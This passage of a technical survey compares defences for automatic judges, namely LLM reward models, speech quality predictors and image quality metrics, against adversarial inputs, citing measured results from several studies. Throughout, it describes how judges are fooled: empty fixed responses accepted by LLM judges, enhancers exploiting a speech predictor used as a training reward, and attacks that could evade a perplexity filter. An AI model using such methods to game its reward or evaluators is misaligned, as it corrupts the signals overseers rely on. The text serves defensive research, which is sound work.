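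Zhao and colleagues used a cheaper method to stop judges from accepting empty responses. They had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these openings as wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the openings and 160,000 ordinary graded answers to produce a judge called Master-RM. It accepted their ten test responses 0.1% of the time on average, and it accepted no single response on more than 2.9% of the questions in any set.

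Most of this improvement came from the ordinary training data. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B accepted the empty responses 12.6% of the time. Other researchers had fine-tuned the same model on the 160,000 graded answers alone, and their judge accepted the empty responses 1.1% of the time, though its worst case was 11.5%. The added openings removed most of the remaining errors and barely changed agreement with human experts (Cohen's kappa was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without).

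None of the ten test responses appeared in the training data, so Master-RM did not memorise them. But they were fixed phrases and symbols, not found by searching for Master-RM's own weaknesses, so other phrases might still fool it.

### An audit of patched speech predictors

Alavi and Williamson tested adversarial training more thoroughly on the speech predictor SSL-MOS. They trained their black-box attacker to alter clips through the EnCodec codec, then used its successful attacks to "patch" the predictor. Each attack provided a pair, consisting of the attacked clip and the same clip passed through the codec without an attack. Fine-tuning added a penalty of

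max(0, 0.5 − (R(unattacked) − R(attacked)))

where R is the predicted score, so the penalty disappears once the attacked clip scores at least half a point lower. The predictor also continued to train on its original human ratings. They did this for three rounds, training a new attacker each time.

A broader version also used attacks through a second codec, DAC, and white-box attacks on the waveform. For comparison, other versions used pairs made without a learned attacker, either by randomly shifting EnCodec's code or by adding ordinary noise. The table shows how often new attacks succeeded under the rule that discounts the codec's own effect. Agreement is the rank correlation with listeners' ratings of whole systems. All figures are averages over three training runs.

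| Predictor | EnCodec attack | DAC attack | White-box attack | Agreement, familiar data | Agreement, 12 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 23% | 7% | 100% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Patched, one round | 5% | 16% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Patched, two rounds | 2% | 14% | 100% | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Patched, three rounds | 14% | 13% | 100% | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Patched against all three attacks | 8% | 2% | 84% | 0.91 | 0.55 |
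| Pairs from random code shifts | 2% | 20% | 100% | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Pairs from ordinary noise | 27% | 23% | 100% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Pairs from white-box attacks | 22% | 23% | 97% | 0.91 | 0.64 |

After three rounds of patching, EnCodec attacks succeeded less often on average, but only because their success rate fell by 38 percentage points in one of the three training runs. In the other two, the attacks succeeded more often on the patched predictor than on the undefended one, by 4 and 7 points. Alavi and Williamson had chosen three rounds in advance, so they report that their prediction failed, although the result after two rounds looks better.

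Random shifts of the code protected the predictor at least as well as learned attacks did. This comparison somewhat favours the random shifts, because they supplied about 19,900 pairs and the patching rounds supplied between 5,800 and 8,900. Still, a developer might get the same protection without training an attacker.

The protection did not extend to other kinds of attack. DAC attacks succeeded more often on predictors patched against EnCodec than on the undefended one. White-box attacks succeeded on 84% to 100% of clips whatever the defence. The broad version did best against white-box attacks, even though its training attacks used only 10 search steps and the test attacks used 50.

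The broad version also lost the most agreement with listeners on unfamiliar data, where its correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.55. Patching worsened predictions most for noisy speech. Alavi and Williamson suggest that a predictor trained to mark down altered clips also marks down clips that are merely noisy. On familiar data, the correlation stayed above 0.9 for every version, so validation on that data alone would not have revealed the drop.

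### Enhancers trained on patched predictors

Patching could still be worthwhile if it made SSL-MOS a safer training reward. When Alavi and Williamson trained their speech enhancer on the unpatched predictor, PESQ fell by 0.23. With the predictor patched for three rounds, the reward rose by about as much as it had with the unpatched one, but PESQ fell by only 0.03. With the predictor trained on random code shifts, PESQ rose by 0.02.

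Other measures improved much less. The signal-to-distortion ratio fell by 6.1 dB with the unpatched predictor, 5.8 dB with the patched one and 5.7 dB with the random-shift one. Estimated intelligibility also fell in all three cases. With only three runs per predictor, the difference in PESQ between the patched and unpatched predictors could be due to chance, and there was no listening test.

The patched predictor's scores did show when an enhancer had exploited a different predictor. Its score for the enhancer fell from 3.72 to 2.77 after the enhancer was trained on the unpatched model. But it gave 3.99 to the enhancer trained on the patched predictor itself, so a developer could not rely on its scores to reveal that exploitation.

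### Guarantees from added noise

A failed attack never rules out a better one. *Certified* defences instead aim to prove that no attack below a certain size can move the score beyond stated limits. In *median smoothing*, the metric scores many copies of an item, each with different random noise, and reports the median. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation s, and an attack's Euclidean size is at most e, the smoothed score must stay between the percentiles

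100 · Φ(−e/s) and 100 · Φ(e/s)

of the unattacked item's noisy scores, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a change of at most s/2, these are the 30.9th and 69.1th percentiles. If they equal 3.4 and 3.7 for a particular photograph, no attack of that size can push its smoothed score outside that range.

The proof works because the attack moves the centre of the noise by only s/2, so the noisy copies before and after the attack overlap heavily. Any set of inputs with a 69.1% probability before the attack still has at least a 50% probability after it. The inputs that score at or below the original 69.1th percentile form such a set. At least half of the attacked copies therefore score no higher than that percentile, so their median can't exceed it. The same argument gives the lower limit.

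The guarantee applies even if the attacker knows about the defence, but it covers only very small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the guarantee in the example covers changes with a Euclidean size of up to 0.25. A change of 8/255 to every value in a colour picture of 384 by 512 pixels has a Euclidean size of about 24, nearly 100 times as large.

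Noise also hides the faults that an image metric is supposed to detect. In *FS-IQA*, Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2025) measured this for three no-reference metrics. With median smoothing, the average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.66 at a noise level of 0.1, 0.38 at 0.25, and about zero at 0.5. Removing the noise with a specially trained denoiser before scoring raised the correlations to 0.86, 0.80 and 0.70, but scoring an image then took 7.9 seconds.

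FS-IQA adds noise to the features that the metric's main network extracts, rather than to the picture itself. The correlation was 0.91 at all three noise levels. Scoring took 33 milliseconds without the guarantee and 6.9 seconds with it, and the method produced no guarantee for 1.5% of pictures. These correlations are not directly comparable with those for noisy pictures, because equal amounts of noise in the features and in the pixels protect against different changes.

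The guarantee is also less secure. Shumitskaya and colleagues convert a limit on feature changes into a limit on pixel changes by dividing the noise level by the largest factor by which the network can magnify a small change to the picture. This treats the network as linear around the picture, so the result is an estimate and not a strict proof.

Another experiment tried ten-step attacks on 100 pictures, far larger than the attacks the guarantee covers. They raised the scores from an undefended metric, KonCept, by up to 60%, while the scores from its defended version fell. But the attacks seem to have been computed on the undefended metric, so the difference may only show that they transferred poorly to the defended one.

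### Making the score less steep

Other defences make a metric less sensitive to small changes but don't guarantee a limit on how much its score can change. Liu, Yang and colleagues' *gradient-norm regularisation* penalises large gradients during training. In *Robustness as Architecture*, Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025) instead added a layer to the network designed to preserve the distance between any two inputs, so that the layer does not magnify an attack. They then removed 10% of the network's weights and briefly retrained it.

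They compared these methods with adversarial training on three no-reference metrics. The gains in the table are in rescaled units, and lower is better. The eight-step column combines budgets from 2/255 to 10/255, so its figures can't be compared with those for the universal pattern.

| Metric | Defence | Correlation with people | Gain, eight-step attack | Gain, universal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
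| Linearity | None | 0.926 | 1.82 | 0.47 |
| | Gradient penalty | 0.904 | 1.48 | 0.19 |
| | Adversarial training | 0.855 | 1.37 | 0.32 |
| | New layer | 0.921 | 1.48 | 0.36 |
| KonCept | None | 0.915 | 1.19 | 1.28 |
| | Gradient penalty | 0.794 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| | Adversarial training | 0.815 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| | New layer | 0.884 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| TReS | None | 0.918 | 1.09 | 0.47 |
| | Gradient penalty | 0.887 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
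| | Adversarial training | 0.886 | 1.09 | 0.43 |
| | New layer | 0.919 | 1.08 | 0.50 |

Adversarial training nearly eliminated the eight-step attack's gain on KonCept, but it lowered the correlation with human ratings by 0.10. The new layer preserved more of the correlation but gave less protection. On TReS, the layer had almost no effect on the eight-step attack, slightly increased the gain from the universal pattern, and halved the small gain from an attack that warps the picture. Meleshin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the layer works for all the tested metrics.

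The defences also add time at different stages. On Linearity, the gradient penalty more than doubled the time per training round but hardly affected scoring time. The new layer, before any weights were removed, nearly tripled the time to score the test pictures.

Eight steps is a short search for a white-box attack. A gradient penalty could also flatten the score around ordinary images but leave errors slightly further away, which a longer search might find.

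### Cleaning the input and combining judges

*Input purification* tries to remove an attack before scoring, for example by denoising the image. It suits quality metrics poorly because it may also remove noise or compression faults that should lower the score. Meleshin and colleagues describe denoising with a diffusion model as a reasonable compromise between robustness and accuracy, but one that requires a lot of computation. An attacker who knows the purification step can try to build an attack that survives it, as they can with random cropping.

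The same problem arises with text. Raina and colleagues reject defences that paraphrase or randomly alter an answer before grading it, because doing so can change the fluency and style that the judge is supposed to assess.

Combining several judges does not change the input. Bukharin and colleagues combined reward models by taking either their average score or that average minus a penalty for disagreement. Adv-RM matched or beat both. The penalty was a poor guide on ordinary answers, where disagreement between two reward models barely correlated with quality (−0.05). The correlation was −0.70 on answers written to mislead.

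An attacker who knows which judges are in an ensemble can target them all. Ochiai and colleagues raised the average score of four speech predictors this way without improving the sound.

Majority voting runs the same judge several times instead of combining different ones. Zhao and colleagues added it together with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Averaged over all five question sets, this cut the share of empty responses that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge accepted from 67% to 51%, but raised it from 13% to 40% for the 7-billion-parameter judge. Because they made both changes at once, their effects can't be separated. The judge also had to write out its reasoning five times per answer, and was still fooled by fixed responses that weren't designed to get around the vote.

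### Detecting unnatural text

Another option is to flag suspicious inputs and leave the judge unchanged. In 2024, Raina and colleagues tried to detect their attack phrases by *perplexity*, which measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. They computed

−(1/n) · log P(text)

where n is the text's length and P is the probability that Mistral-7B assigns to it, and flagged every text above a threshold.

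Half of the test texts contained an attack phrase. The best F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks caught), was between about 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 0.67 for flagging every text. For one two-word phrase, the best threshold caught 99% of the attacks but also flagged about 85% of the unaltered texts.

Detection would be harder in practice, where attacks are presumably much rarer. For a four-word phrase with one of the best results, the detector caught 85% of the attacks and wrongly flagged about 23% of the unaltered texts. If only one text in 100 contained the phrase, about 96% of the flags would be false alarms.

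Raina and colleagues concluded that comparative scoring is an effective defence against the most threatening attacks, though it takes more computation than absolute scoring. They acknowledged that an attacker could adapt to a perplexity check, for example by searching only for phrases that read naturally, but did not test such an attack.
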